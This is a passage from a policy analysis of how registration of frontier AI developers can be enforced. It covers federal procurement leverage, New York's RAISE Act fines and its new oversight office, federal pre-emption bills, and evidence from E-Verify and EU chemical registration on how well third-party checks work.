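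Total federal spending on AI models is harder to estimate, because agencies buy many models as part of cloud and software contracts. The data firm Govini counted $3.3 billion of federal contract spending on AI in fiscal year 2022, including uses such as drones and image recognition that have little to do with frontier models. If that spending had since tripled to about $10 billion and one developer won a tenth of it, the sales would equal 2% of OpenAI's revenue.

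On these figures, a large developer could afford to give up its government sales, but it would do so only if registering cost more than the profit on those sales. Registration is cheap. In the earlier example it cost $2 million, which a developer making a 30% profit on its federal sales would cover with about $6.7 million in sales. The threat of losing government business is therefore strong enough to make OpenAI register its models, though not to make it redesign them.

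The threat is stronger for companies that also sell the government other things. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Defense Department cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, and debarment would put all such business at risk. The threat has no direct effect on developers that sell nothing to the government, including Chinese developers that agencies wouldn't buy from anyway, start-ups that serve only private customers, companies that keep a model for internal use and many publishers of open-weight models. These are also the developers a government is least likely to know about. A procurement rule would mostly bring in companies that would have registered under a light legal duty, and governments would need other measures to reach the rest.

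Exclusion from government contracts can also cost a developer private business. When the government tried to exclude Anthropic in 2026, the company's finance chief told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year, because private customers with federal business might leave as well. A registration rule would seldom cause such alarm, since a developer could end its exclusion by registering.

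### What courts said about excluding Anthropic

The dispute was over how the Defense Department could use Claude. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the department reportedly demanded that Anthropic let it use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

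Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute, denied it a fair procedure and stretched the statute beyond its purpose. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause another designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an armed conflict.

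Both rulings were preliminary, and they differ on how much courts should defer to the government. Neither implies that an agency must buy from a developer whose terms it dislikes. The objections arose because the government excluded one company immediately and everywhere, for reasons that looked like retaliation. A registration rule would avoid most of these objections if it covered every developer above a published threshold, gave notice and let any of them qualify by filing. An official could still misuse it by suspending a critic's registration, so the grounds for suspension would need to be narrow.

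The same dispute could have arisen over GSA's clause. The March 2026 draft gave the government a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing requests because of its maker's policies. GSA removed both terms in June. A developer might reasonably worry that agencies will later add such demands to a registration condition, because an agency can revise a contract clause much more easily than Congress can amend a law.

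### How far an agency can go without a statute

No statute required GSA to write its AI clause. GSA relied on a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, according to Wiley's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. An executive order also requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) notes in *'Hallelujah'*, which is why the final text retains traces of those principles. Palantir argued in its comments that GSA had no independent power to make a government-wide rule. The October clause applies to GSA's own contracts, but its practical reach is wide because so many agencies buy through them.

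The broader power comes from a 1949 law that lets the president set policies for economical and efficient procurement. Courts disagree on how far that power extends. Several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's attempt to use it to make contractors vaccinate their staff against Covid-19, and appeals courts split over his minimum wage for contractors' workers. Both sides accept that a contract condition needs some connection to the government's interests as a buyer.

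Registering the models an agency buys is clearly connected to procurement, because the agency wants to know who made its software, who else depends on it and whom to call when it fails. A rule requiring a developer to register every frontier model it had trained, including those it never sold to the government, would look more like regulation of the company, and a court could well require a statute authorizing it. A court might also require one for a ban on contractors' use of unregistered models outside their government work. Section 889 imposed a ban that broad, but Congress enacted it.

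Agencies may already have some discretion to act against an unregistered supplier where another law requires registration. GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) lists legal and compliance problems among the supply-chain risks that can lead a contracting officer to remove a product, end a contract or decline to extend it. An officer could treat a developer's failure to register under state law as such a risk, though a single missed filing would be a weak reason to cancel a large contract.

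A federal agency would also need a registry to check against, and no federal registry exists. It could consult New York's public list of registered developers, but that list names companies, not models. Or GSA could require each seller to file a short description of any frontier model in its product. GSA would need the White House budget office's approval to ask ten or more companies the same questions, and it would learn only about models that somebody wanted to sell to the government. GSA could add the requirement in the next revision of its clause, but a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly, whereas only Congress can repeal section 889.

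## The case for penalising the developer alone, as New York does

New York will fine large frontier developers that don't register, and nobody else has to check whether they have. This is the most direct approach, and the argument for going no further is that only a handful of companies train frontier models and the whole industry knows who they are. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a training run above 10^26 operations has offices, lawyers and customers, so a regulator can contact it directly.

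If the regulator already knows who should register, third-party checks cost a lot and find little. If a million American businesses each spent $50 a year looking up registration numbers, the total would be $50 million, whereas eight developers that each spent $50,000 on their own filings would spend $400,000. Penalising the developer alone would also spare buyers the work of finding out which models are above the threshold and replacing software when a registration lapses.

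### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, made the fullest case for focusing on companies. They think laws that apply to models rely too much on training compute, an increasingly poor guide to a model's abilities. Laws about how people use AI place duties on many businesses and miss dangers, such as theft of a model, that arise before anyone outside the developer uses it. A developer's security, testing and internal use of AI affect all its models, so Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. They suggest the law could apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development, which would spare start-ups.

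Ball and Ramakrishnan address which companies should have safety duties. They do not argue for a registry like New York's, so their argument supports the state's choice of which companies to bind more than its choice of what information to collect.

New York's law also follows their approach only partly, because a developer must meet a compute test as well as a revenue test. A rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations doesn't have to register. Neither does a company that trains a much larger model with investors' money before it has any sales. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill in late October 2026 that would address the second case. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill's new duties would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over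 three years, whatever their revenue.

### What section 1428 requires

Section 1428 of the RAISE Act sets out the duty to register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version of the Act on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of oversight costs.

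The word "develop" extends the duty to models that the public never sees. Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, a developer would have to register a model only before giving the public access to it. In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it may have to file months before release. But the Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only there does not have to file.

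The disclosure statement must give:

- the developer's name and every other name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its principal owners;
- a main contact for government inquiries and two further contacts.

The rule on owners requires much more disclosure from private companies than public ones. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer only has to list owners of 50% or more. Google's list might therefore contain only its own parent companies.

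Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes hands. The last condition is odd, since the statement doesn't have to name any models. Without a new law, the office that receives the statement could ask for a list of models and the compute used to train each one, because the Act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and lets the office adopt rules to implement it. Such a list would bring New York much closer to McKernon and colleagues' registry, though a developer might object that asking for it goes beyond implementing a law about companies.

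Developers that register have a small financial reason to report a competitor that hasn't, because the state will divide the cost of running the office among large frontier developers. They will pay "pro rata", but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers paid equal shares, each would owe $1.25 million. If one didn't register and the state divided the bill among the other seven, each would owe about $1.43 million.

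### A list of companies

New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. Because the state registers companies rather than models, it issues no registration numbers for models and cannot suspend a single model's registration.

A developer must also publish a report on its own website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A customer could learn a good deal about a model by combining these reports with the state's list, though the reports need not give the model's training compute.

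The Act doesn't require any customer to do this. According to DWT, companies that only use, license or host other companies' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. A software company that fine-tunes a frontier model on medical letters doesn't become a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used to train the model.

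The penalty clause is less carefully worded. It applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define, without a disclosure filed "as required by this section". Taken alone, "any person" could include a cloud company that runs the model. But the section requires only large frontier developers to file, so a court would probably limit the penalty to them.

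### The daily fine and the Attorney General's penalties

A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The oversight office can impose the fine without suing, but must first give the developer notice and a hearing. The fine is for "each day" without a filing, which suggests that days before the notice count too. The office can also collect any unpaid share of its costs from the developer.

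The Attorney General can sue for much larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the Act requires it to publish or transmit. It's unclear whether a disclosure statement is such a document, because section 1428 requires developers to "file" it.

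A developer would argue that the legislature chose a different word and set a separate, smaller penalty for this failure. The state could reply that filing a document with an office ordinarily means transmitting it there. The legislature also made the daily fine apply in addition to "any other penalty or liability" under the Act. The state's reading seems slightly better, but a court could adopt either. State officials have not clarified this. When the registration portal opened, a spokesperson declined to detail what action the state could take against companies that don't register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

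A company that hides altogether would risk larger penalties, because it would also break other parts of the Act. In one year, it might fail to publish its safety framework and a report on one new model, and fail to send the state four quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. If a court treated these as six separate violations and imposed the maximum for each, the company would owe $16 million:

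**$1 million + (5 × $3 million) = $16 million**

But that sum is the penalty for a company that hides its safety practices. A company that published everything but refused to register would owe $365,000 for a full year, or $1.365 million if the Attorney General's first penalty also applied.

### When $365,000 is enough

Under New York's law, A is small in the opening inequality, C < p × (F + S) + A, because no customer has to ask whether the developer has registered. S is also close to zero unless a court orders the developer to stop selling its model. The pressure to register therefore comes mainly from the chance of detection, p, and the fine, F.

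A fine of $365,000 a year is 0.073% of the $500 million revenue threshold. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, about the same as OpenAI's, takes in that much in four minutes.

Registering in New York may also cost less than the $2 million in the earlier example. Suppose a developer would spend $50,000 on the paperwork and owe $1.25 million as its share of the office's costs. If the office detects an unregistered developer, it can collect that share as well as the fine. With S and A at zero, the developer will register if

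**$50,000 + $1,250,000 < p × ($365,000 + $1,250,000)**

Registering is cheaper than not registering only if the chance of detection is above about 80%. For a company as famous as OpenAI or Google, detection is practically certain. Such a company would save $50,000 of paperwork by not registering but pay a $365,000 fine, so registering makes financial sense. A developer with a 10% chance of detection would expect to lose only $161,500 by not registering, compared with the $1.3 million cost of registering. New York's fine is therefore large enough to make well-known companies register, but much too small for any others.

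#### Fines as a share of turnover

The original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, set maximum penalties ten times as high as those the Attorney General can seek now. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists them as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A US Senate bill from the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would fine violators $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The table compares these sums with a fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's rate for general-purpose models.

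| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's daily fine, for a year | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.0007% |
| New York Attorney General, first violation | up to $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act of 2025, first violation | up to $10 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| Senate bill, for a year | $365 million | 73% | 0.73% |
| 3% of turnover | $15 million or $1.5 billion | 3% | 3% |

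The Senate bill's fine shows why McKernon and colleagues prefer a percentage. That fine would take most of the smaller company's annual revenue but less than 1% of the larger one's. The legislature also doesn't have to update a percentage as the industry grows.

But a 3% fine would be far too high for some failures to register. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion for leaving out an office address. The problem is worse for a company like Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. Such a fine might also be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to confiscate $357,144 in cash from a traveller who had failed to report that he was taking it out of the country. The Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence that had caused little harm. It is unsettled whether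 the protection against excessive fines extends to companies, but a developer facing a billion-dollar fine for a missing form would certainly cite the case.

A better design would begin with a small fine and raise it for developers that refuse to comply. A state could charge $1,000 a day for the first 30 days after it gives notice, and then 0.01% of annual turnover a day. At that second rate, the smaller company would owe $50,000 a day and the larger one $5 million. A developer that had made an honest mistake could register within the 30 days and owe at most $30,000, while one that held out would soon owe much more than registration would have cost.

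Even a high fine would not reach developers that the state never detects. It is most useful against a known company that refuses to file.

### Reputation, contracts and court orders

A large developer has other reasons to register. Journalists and customers would easily notice if it were missing from a public list that includes all its main competitors. Banks and hospitals may ask whether it has registered, even though no law requires them to, because they don't want a supplier that is openly breaking the law. Some sales would then depend on registration, so A would no longer be zero. Reputation matters less to a developer that has few American customers or gives its models away.

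The choice of regulator might strengthen this effect. New York put the oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department could encourage those companies to ask whether their AI suppliers have registered. This would add a third-party check in one industry, though the RAISE Act does not call for it.

Contract law gives developers another reason to file a disclosure statement. In the earlier dispute over a $10 million payment, the developer's first argument was that no law prohibited the sale. That argument is difficult to make in New York, where a large frontier developer may not deploy a frontier model without a current statement. The developer could still make its other arguments, but a company with many large contracts would probably spend the $50,000 on paperwork rather than rely on them.

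#### Could a court stop the developer?

The strongest threat would be an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The RAISE Act's section on penalties doesn't mention injunctions, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law, and continuing a single illegal act counts as persistent. Operating a frontier model for months without a disclosure statement appears to meet that definition.

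An injunction could cost a developer far more than the fine. New York accounts for about 8% of the US economy. A developer with $500 million in revenue, all from the United States, would earn about $40 million a year in New York if its sales there matched that share. Losing those sales for a month would cost it $3.3 million, nine times the annual fine. But a judge would be reluctant to cut off every New York customer over a missing form, and would more likely order the developer to file by a certain date. If the developer ignored that order, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose heavier fines.

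The bill that Gounardes and Wright introduced in October would expressly allow the Attorney General to seek court orders. According to StateScoop, these orders could halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. The state could also limit the computing power developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The bill is aimed at dangerous development, so a late filing alone would be a poor reason to use these powers.

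A Chinese company that met both thresholds and offered its model to New Yorkers would also have to register, but if it had no assets in the United States, it could ignore an injunction as easily as a fine. An injunction against the developer alone would also leave resellers and cloud providers free to keep selling and hosting the model, unless the state could show that they were acting together with the developer.

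### The portal and the new offices

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the registration portal, which opened on 10 November 2026, less than eight weeks before the deadline. Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register, but the mid-November report by EconoTimes does not name any company that had done so. The state's list in January will be the first real evidence of compliance, although the state could have named most of the likely registrants in advance.

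DIGIT is small and new. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. DIGIT also has to handle incident reports, read quarterly risk summaries and produce an annual report from 2028. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and state funding, will help it review developers' safety frameworks.

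A handful of staff can manage a registry with perhaps ten entries. They can send reminders, compare the filings with a list of well-known developers and prepare a hearing for any developer that hasn't filed. Searching for little-known developers would take more people and different skills. The charge on developers at least gives DIGIT a source of money that many state AI offices lack. In a November survey of state technology officials, 56% of respondents had no dedicated budget for AI and 75% called a lack of staff a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

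On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which was still hiring at the time. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images and help with other investigations, so it will have to divide its attention between missing disclosure statements and cases in which people have been hurt.

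### The threat of federal pre-emption

New York may lose its registry to pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. DWT thinks the RAISE Act could be a prime target. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the Act violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The registration clause should be among the easier parts to defend, since states have long required companies to file their names and addresses.

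Congress is the greater threat because it can displace state laws by statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would almost certainly have covered New York's registry.

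Obernolte, Trahan and other members then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It aims to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that it would displace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but leave states free to set conditions for the AI they buy. New York could therefore keep a registration rule for its own contracts.

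The sponsors' summary lists the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would override. New York might still argue that a requirement to file names, owners and addresses isn't a transparency rule as the bill uses the term. The RAISE Act also has a severability clause, which lets the rest of the law survive if a court strikes down one part. But if only section 1428 survived, New York would have a list of developers, and the office that keeps it would have little to oversee.

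*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act for lacking a clause that ties pre-emption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving developers subject to neither federal nor state rules. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

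Both federal proposals impose duties on developers and do not require customers to check registration. The June draft left most companies that use or supply other companies' models outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary, the FRONTIER Act would require developers above certain thresholds to register, publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits by licensed outside organisations. The audits would cover the developer's own compliance, so they would give buyers and cloud providers no reason to ask for a registration number. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed could face criminal charges and a civil penalty of up to $10 million.

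## Whether sellers, buyers and employers check when the law tells them to

New York's law and the federal bills leave a developer's customers out of enforcement. McKernon and colleagues would include them, citing three American precedents: employers check whether new workers may legally work, banks check who their customers are, and pharmacies check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. They give no figures on how well these duties work. The record for employers is poor. In four states that required a check on every new hire, employers made little more than half of the checks in 2017. In 2008, the system employers used for these checks wrongly cleared about half of the unauthorised workers submitted to it. European inspectors have found fewer violations of the rule against selling unregistered chemicals, except where the chemical was an ingredient in something else.

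### How E-Verify works

E-Verify is the US government's online system for checking new workers. Most American employers don't have to use it, though McKernon and colleagues describe it as a requirement. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*, nearly 1.4 million employers, or 14% of the total, were using it in June 2025. Ten states require all or most employers to use it.

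The employer enters the new worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status, and the system compares them with federal records. It clears most workers at once. If the details don't match, the worker has eight working days to contest the result. The employer must dismiss a worker who doesn't contest the result or can't resolve the mismatch.

### How many hires employers check

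Arizona, Alabama, South Carolina and Mississippi require employers to check every new hire through E-Verify. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the system, estimated compliance by dividing E-Verify checks in each state by new hires in census data. Its estimate for the four states combined was about 56% in the second quarter of 2017.

| State | Second quarter of 2012 | Second quarter of 2017 | Highest quarter |
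|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 62% | 59% | 67% |
| Alabama | 54% | 61% | 66% |
| South Carolina | 50% | 55% | 62% |
| Mississippi | 45% | 46% | 53% |

Alabama's rate rose from 40% to 60% in the first year of its mandate and then levelled off. The others show no lasting improvement after their first year or so.

These are rough estimates. Employers sometimes submit the same worker twice, so the true share may be lower. The rate also drops in almost every fourth quarter, and in Arizona it fell from 67% to 45% between the third and fourth quarters of 2015. Seasonal hiring, or the way agencies count it, seems a better explanation than a sudden change in employers' attitudes to the law.

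It is also unclear how much of the checking the mandates caused. In a later review, the Cato Institute reported that the number of checks nationally in 2018 equalled 37% of new hires, which suggests that mandates help. But Route Fifty's *E-Verify Immigrant Job Screening Is a Game of Chicken* (2018) gives rates of 66% for Arkansas and 65% for Delaware, which had no mandates, and 60% for Alabama, which had one. Arkansas and Delaware are home to large poultry companies, Tyson Foods and Perdue respectively, and large employers use E-Verify much more than small ones do. In 2014, businesses with fewer than ten workers made up 61% of employers but less than 13% of E-Verify's users.

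#### Fines for employers

Employers who skip the check run little risk. Under Arizona's law, repeat offenders can lose their business, but the state has fined only three companies for employing unauthorised workers since 2008 and prosecuted none, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Federal fines over illegal hiring averaged $33.6 million a year between 2005 and 2023, or a little over $3 a year for each of roughly 10 million employers.

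Federal law also punishes only employers who knowingly hire unauthorised workers, so an employer that accepts a forged document can say it did not know. A law that penalised buyers only for knowingly using an unregistered model would have the same weakness. McKernon and colleagues would avoid this by penalising the failure to check.

More fines might not be enough. South Carolina regularly fines employers for missed checks, whether or not they have hired anyone illegally, yet its rate in mid-2017 was four points below Arizona's. This counts against the idea that employers will comply as soon as a state starts issuing fines, but it doesn't prove that fines are useless, because the two states differ in other ways.

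### How often E-Verify is wrong

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the research company Westat's evaluation of E-Verify, covering September 2007 to June 2008. Westat surveyed 2,320 employers online, visited 109, interviewed 424 workers and analysed the system's records. It could rarely establish whether a worker was authorised, so it estimated the error rates with a statistical model. The estimates for every 1,000 checks between April and June 2008 were as follows.

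| | Cleared at first | Not cleared at first |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised workers | 931 | 7 |
| Unauthorised workers | 33 | 29 |

E-Verify gave the right answer about 96% of the time, mainly because most workers are authorised. It wrongly cleared about 54% of unauthorised workers (plausible range 37% to 64%) and wrongly flagged about 0.8% of authorised workers.

Most of the wrongly cleared workers had used the details of someone else who was allowed to work. The system could confirm that the name and number matched, but not that they belonged to the person presenting them. A developer could likewise supply a different model under a registered model's number.

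E-Verify is meant to close the gap by showing the employer a photograph from government files to compare with the worker's document. DHS OIG's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the system had cleared about 280,000 non-citizens in fiscal year 2019 without this comparison. It had cleared about 613,000 other people despite errors in checking their driving licences. These are counts of skipped or faulty checks, and many of the people were probably authorised to work. USCIS, the agency in charge, also could not monitor whether employers compared the photographs.

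Wrongful flags have become rarer. *Statement of Jessie Hahn* (2025), congressional testimony for an immigrants' rights group that opposes expanding E-Verify, cites a 2012 Westat study that put them at 0.3%. In the same study, 6% of final rejections went to authorised workers. Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019) warns against comparing the accuracy of rejections with the 54% figure, because the accuracy of rejections leaves out everyone the system cleared. If E-Verify rejected one unauthorised worker and cleared all other unauthorised workers, its rejections would still be 100% accurate.

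#### What the checks achieve together

Combining the share of hires checked with the share of unauthorised workers caught gives a rough idea of what a mandate achieves. If employers check 56% of hires and the system catches 46% of the unauthorised workers among them, then

**0.56 × 0.46 ≈ 0.26**

or about a quarter of unauthorised hires would fail a check. This is an inference from figures nine years apart, and it assumes that employers check unauthorised workers as often as anyone else. In practice, enrolment is lower in industries that employ many of them, so the real share is probably smaller.

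Even patchy checks can lower the wages of unauthorised workers. After Arizona introduced its mandate, unauthorised men's wages there fell by 8% and women's by 1%, according to a study by Dallas Federal Reserve economists cited by the Cato Institute. But most of these workers stayed employed, and the number of unauthorised workers nationwide remained at about 8 million between 2007 and 2016 while the number of checks rose tenfold.

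E-Verify is a harder test of third-party checks than model registration would be. An unauthorised worker generally can't become authorised by filling in a form, so their only choices are to evade the check, find an employer who doesn't check, or leave. A developer that fails a check, however, can then register. Chemical companies are in a similar position, so the European evidence is more relevant to AI.

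### Unregistered chemicals in the EU

Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), unless an exemption applies. An importer need not register a substance if the foreign manufacturer's appointed EU representative has done so, but the importer must check that the registration covers its goods. A buyer of AI would make a similar check.

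ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) describes inspections of 813 companies in 28 countries during 2019. Inspectors examined 1,193 substances that needed registration and found that 77 (6.5%) had no registration. The true rate may have been higher, because inspectors did not fully report the further missing registrations they noticed at some companies. They issued fines in 17 cases and filed criminal complaints or referred the matter to prosecutors in 36.

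Large companies did not do noticeably better than small ones. Inspectors found 89 breaches of all the kinds they looked for at small and medium-sized companies and 91 at larger ones, although the smaller companies made up more than 60% of those inspected. A frontier developer's customers may therefore need supervision even if they are large and have compliance departments. But the 2019 project left out distributors, so it measured whether manufacturers and importers had registered, not whether resellers had checked.

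#### Pure substances and mixtures

A second project in 2024 focused on imports. According to ECHA's *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles* (2025), inspectors checked 803 imported substances that needed registration and found that 146 (18%) did not comply, nearly always because nobody had registered them. The non-compliance rate was 7% for substances imported on their own and 32% for those in mixtures, such as cleaning products.

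ECHA attributes the high rate for mixtures mainly to companies not knowing the registration rules. Importers of these mixtures also often didn't know which substances they were selling, according to Textination's *One out of three of substances in mixtures was missing a REACH*, which reproduces the agency's announcement. A company can't look up an ingredient that its supplier hasn't named. A hospital that buys a program without knowing which model it uses would have the same difficulty, though it would usually have only one or two models to ask about.

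Neither project used a random sample. Henrik Hedlund, who chairs the forum of national inspectors, said in an ECHA podcast that inspectors had targeted shipments where they expected violations. The 18% therefore overstates the problem among imports generally, and the rise from 6.5% in 2019 doesn't show that compliance got worse. The difference between pure substances and mixtures is more informative because both figures come from the same project, but inspectors may have chosen targets differently for each.

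#### Customs officers and specialists

Customs officers can hold goods at the border until a specialist has looked at them, so a missing registration can immediately delay a shipment. When inspectors found violations before release, the authorities almost always blocked the goods or demanded corrections first. But 80% of the registration checks in 2024 used customs records without delaying the goods.

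Who made the check also seems to have mattered. Customs officers and chemicals inspectors working together found a breach in 14% of 63 checks, while customs officers working alone found none in 23. With so few checks, the officers working alone would have found none about one time in twenty by chance, even if 12% of products were in breach, as in the project overall. Still, it makes sense that a specialist would spot a missing registration that a general inspector overlooked. An AI registry could avoid much of this problem by making its list simple enough for an ordinary purchasing department to use.

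### Banks and Chinese chatbots

Bank checks are more demanding than looking up a registration number. As McKernon and colleagues note, a bank must also assess what the customer does and whether the money comes from a legitimate source. These judgements are expensive and more prone to error.

The estimated $40.7 billion that US financial institutions spent on compliance in 2022 suggests that large companies will pay for checks when they fear their regulator. The figure doesn't show how much crime the checks detect. A useful measure of that would compare the reports banks send to the authorities with the crimes investigators later confirmed, including those the banks missed. Counting the reports alone wouldn't be enough, because a bank that fears a fine has reason to report customers who have done nothing wrong.

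China's filing requirement for chatbots is the nearest comparison in AI. An app store could refuse to list a chatbot that had no filing number, just as a cloud marketplace could refuse an unregistered model. A researcher could measure how thoroughly app stores check only by sampling the chatbots they offer and looking each one up in the official records. News that a store had removed some unfiled chatbots would not show how many remained. The inferences below about frontier models rest on E-Verify and REACH, not on results from banks or China.

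### Which conditions hold for frontier models

The table compares the conditions that seem to have mattered most for checks on workers and chemicals. The entries for frontier models are inferences, because no government has yet required buyers or cloud providers to check a model's registration.

| Condition | E-Verify | Chemical imports | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear entry to look up | Yes, but workers can borrow another person's details | Yes, if the importer knows the ingredients | Yes, if the registry gives each model a number |
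| Knowing who must register | Easy: employers check every new hire | Hard: small quantities and some uses are exempt | Hard: buyers can't see training compute |
| Cost of refusing | The employer loses a worker | The importer loses a shipment | Small for most buyers, large for a cloud provider |
| An inspector behind the checker | Rarely | In regular campaigns, often with customs | Feasible for a few large companies |
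| Ease of going elsewhere | Easy, since many employers don't check | Harder, since goods pass through customs | Hard through large sellers, easy for open-weight models |

#### A few large checkers

The small number of sellers is the greatest advantage. Immigration authorities would have to supervise millions of employers, and in most years since 1986 federal prosecutors have charged fewer than 15 of them. A regulator supervising ten cloud providers and marketplaces could audit each one every year. These companies have lawyers, keep records and would lose a lot if they could no longer operate in the country.

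Checking doesn't have to be thorough to persuade a commercial developer to register. In the opening example, putting a little under $1.5 million of sales at risk was enough, or about 0.3% of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. Even if that company's customers checked as carelessly as employers in the four states, more than half of its sales could be at risk.

That reasoning applies to a developer that could easily register but hasn't bothered, not to one that is determined to stay hidden. A developer of the second kind could look for customers that don't check, as unauthorised workers look for employers that don't. The customers most willing to use an unregistered model would probably also be the least careful about the law. Third-party checks should therefore be good at getting ordinary companies to register, but much less reliable at stopping developers that are set on avoiding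 registration.

#### What checkers stand to lose

Most buyers of AI can refuse an unregistered model more easily than a farm can turn away a worker at harvest time, because they can choose a registered model of similar quality. Refusing is harder for cloud providers, since turning away one large developer cost about $42 million in the earlier example. The low use of E-Verify in industries that depend on unauthorised workers suggests that cloud providers would be tempted to skip the check, so a regulator should inspect them more often than buyers.

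Companies also need to know that an honest check will protect them. In 2025 a police department in Maine hired an officer whom E-Verify had cleared but who had no valid permission to work. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, which runs E-Verify, called the police department's reliance on it "reckless", according to the Migration Policy Institute. Employers have less reason to check if they can be blamed even after a clean result. Under the defence suggested earlier, a dated record of the search would protect buyers of AI.

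The registry also has to stay open. E-Verify went offline from 1 to 9 October 2025 because of a government shutdown, and employers who used it couldn't promptly confirm that new workers were eligible to work. If a law required buyers to check the registry before every purchase, a similar closure would delay sales of registered models. The law could let buyers go ahead during a closure and check afterwards.

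#### A threshold that buyers can't see

Chemical importers have to work out which substances must be registered, and AI buyers would have to do the same for models. An employer required to use E-Verify for every hire doesn't have to work out which workers are covered. In the 2024 inspections, 408 of the 1,211 substances checked, or about a third, were exempt, for example because the company imported less than a tonne a year. The label on a drum doesn't show whether its contents are exempt. In 2019, inspectors also found companies that had wrongly claimed an exemption or relied on a representative's registration that didn't cover their goods.

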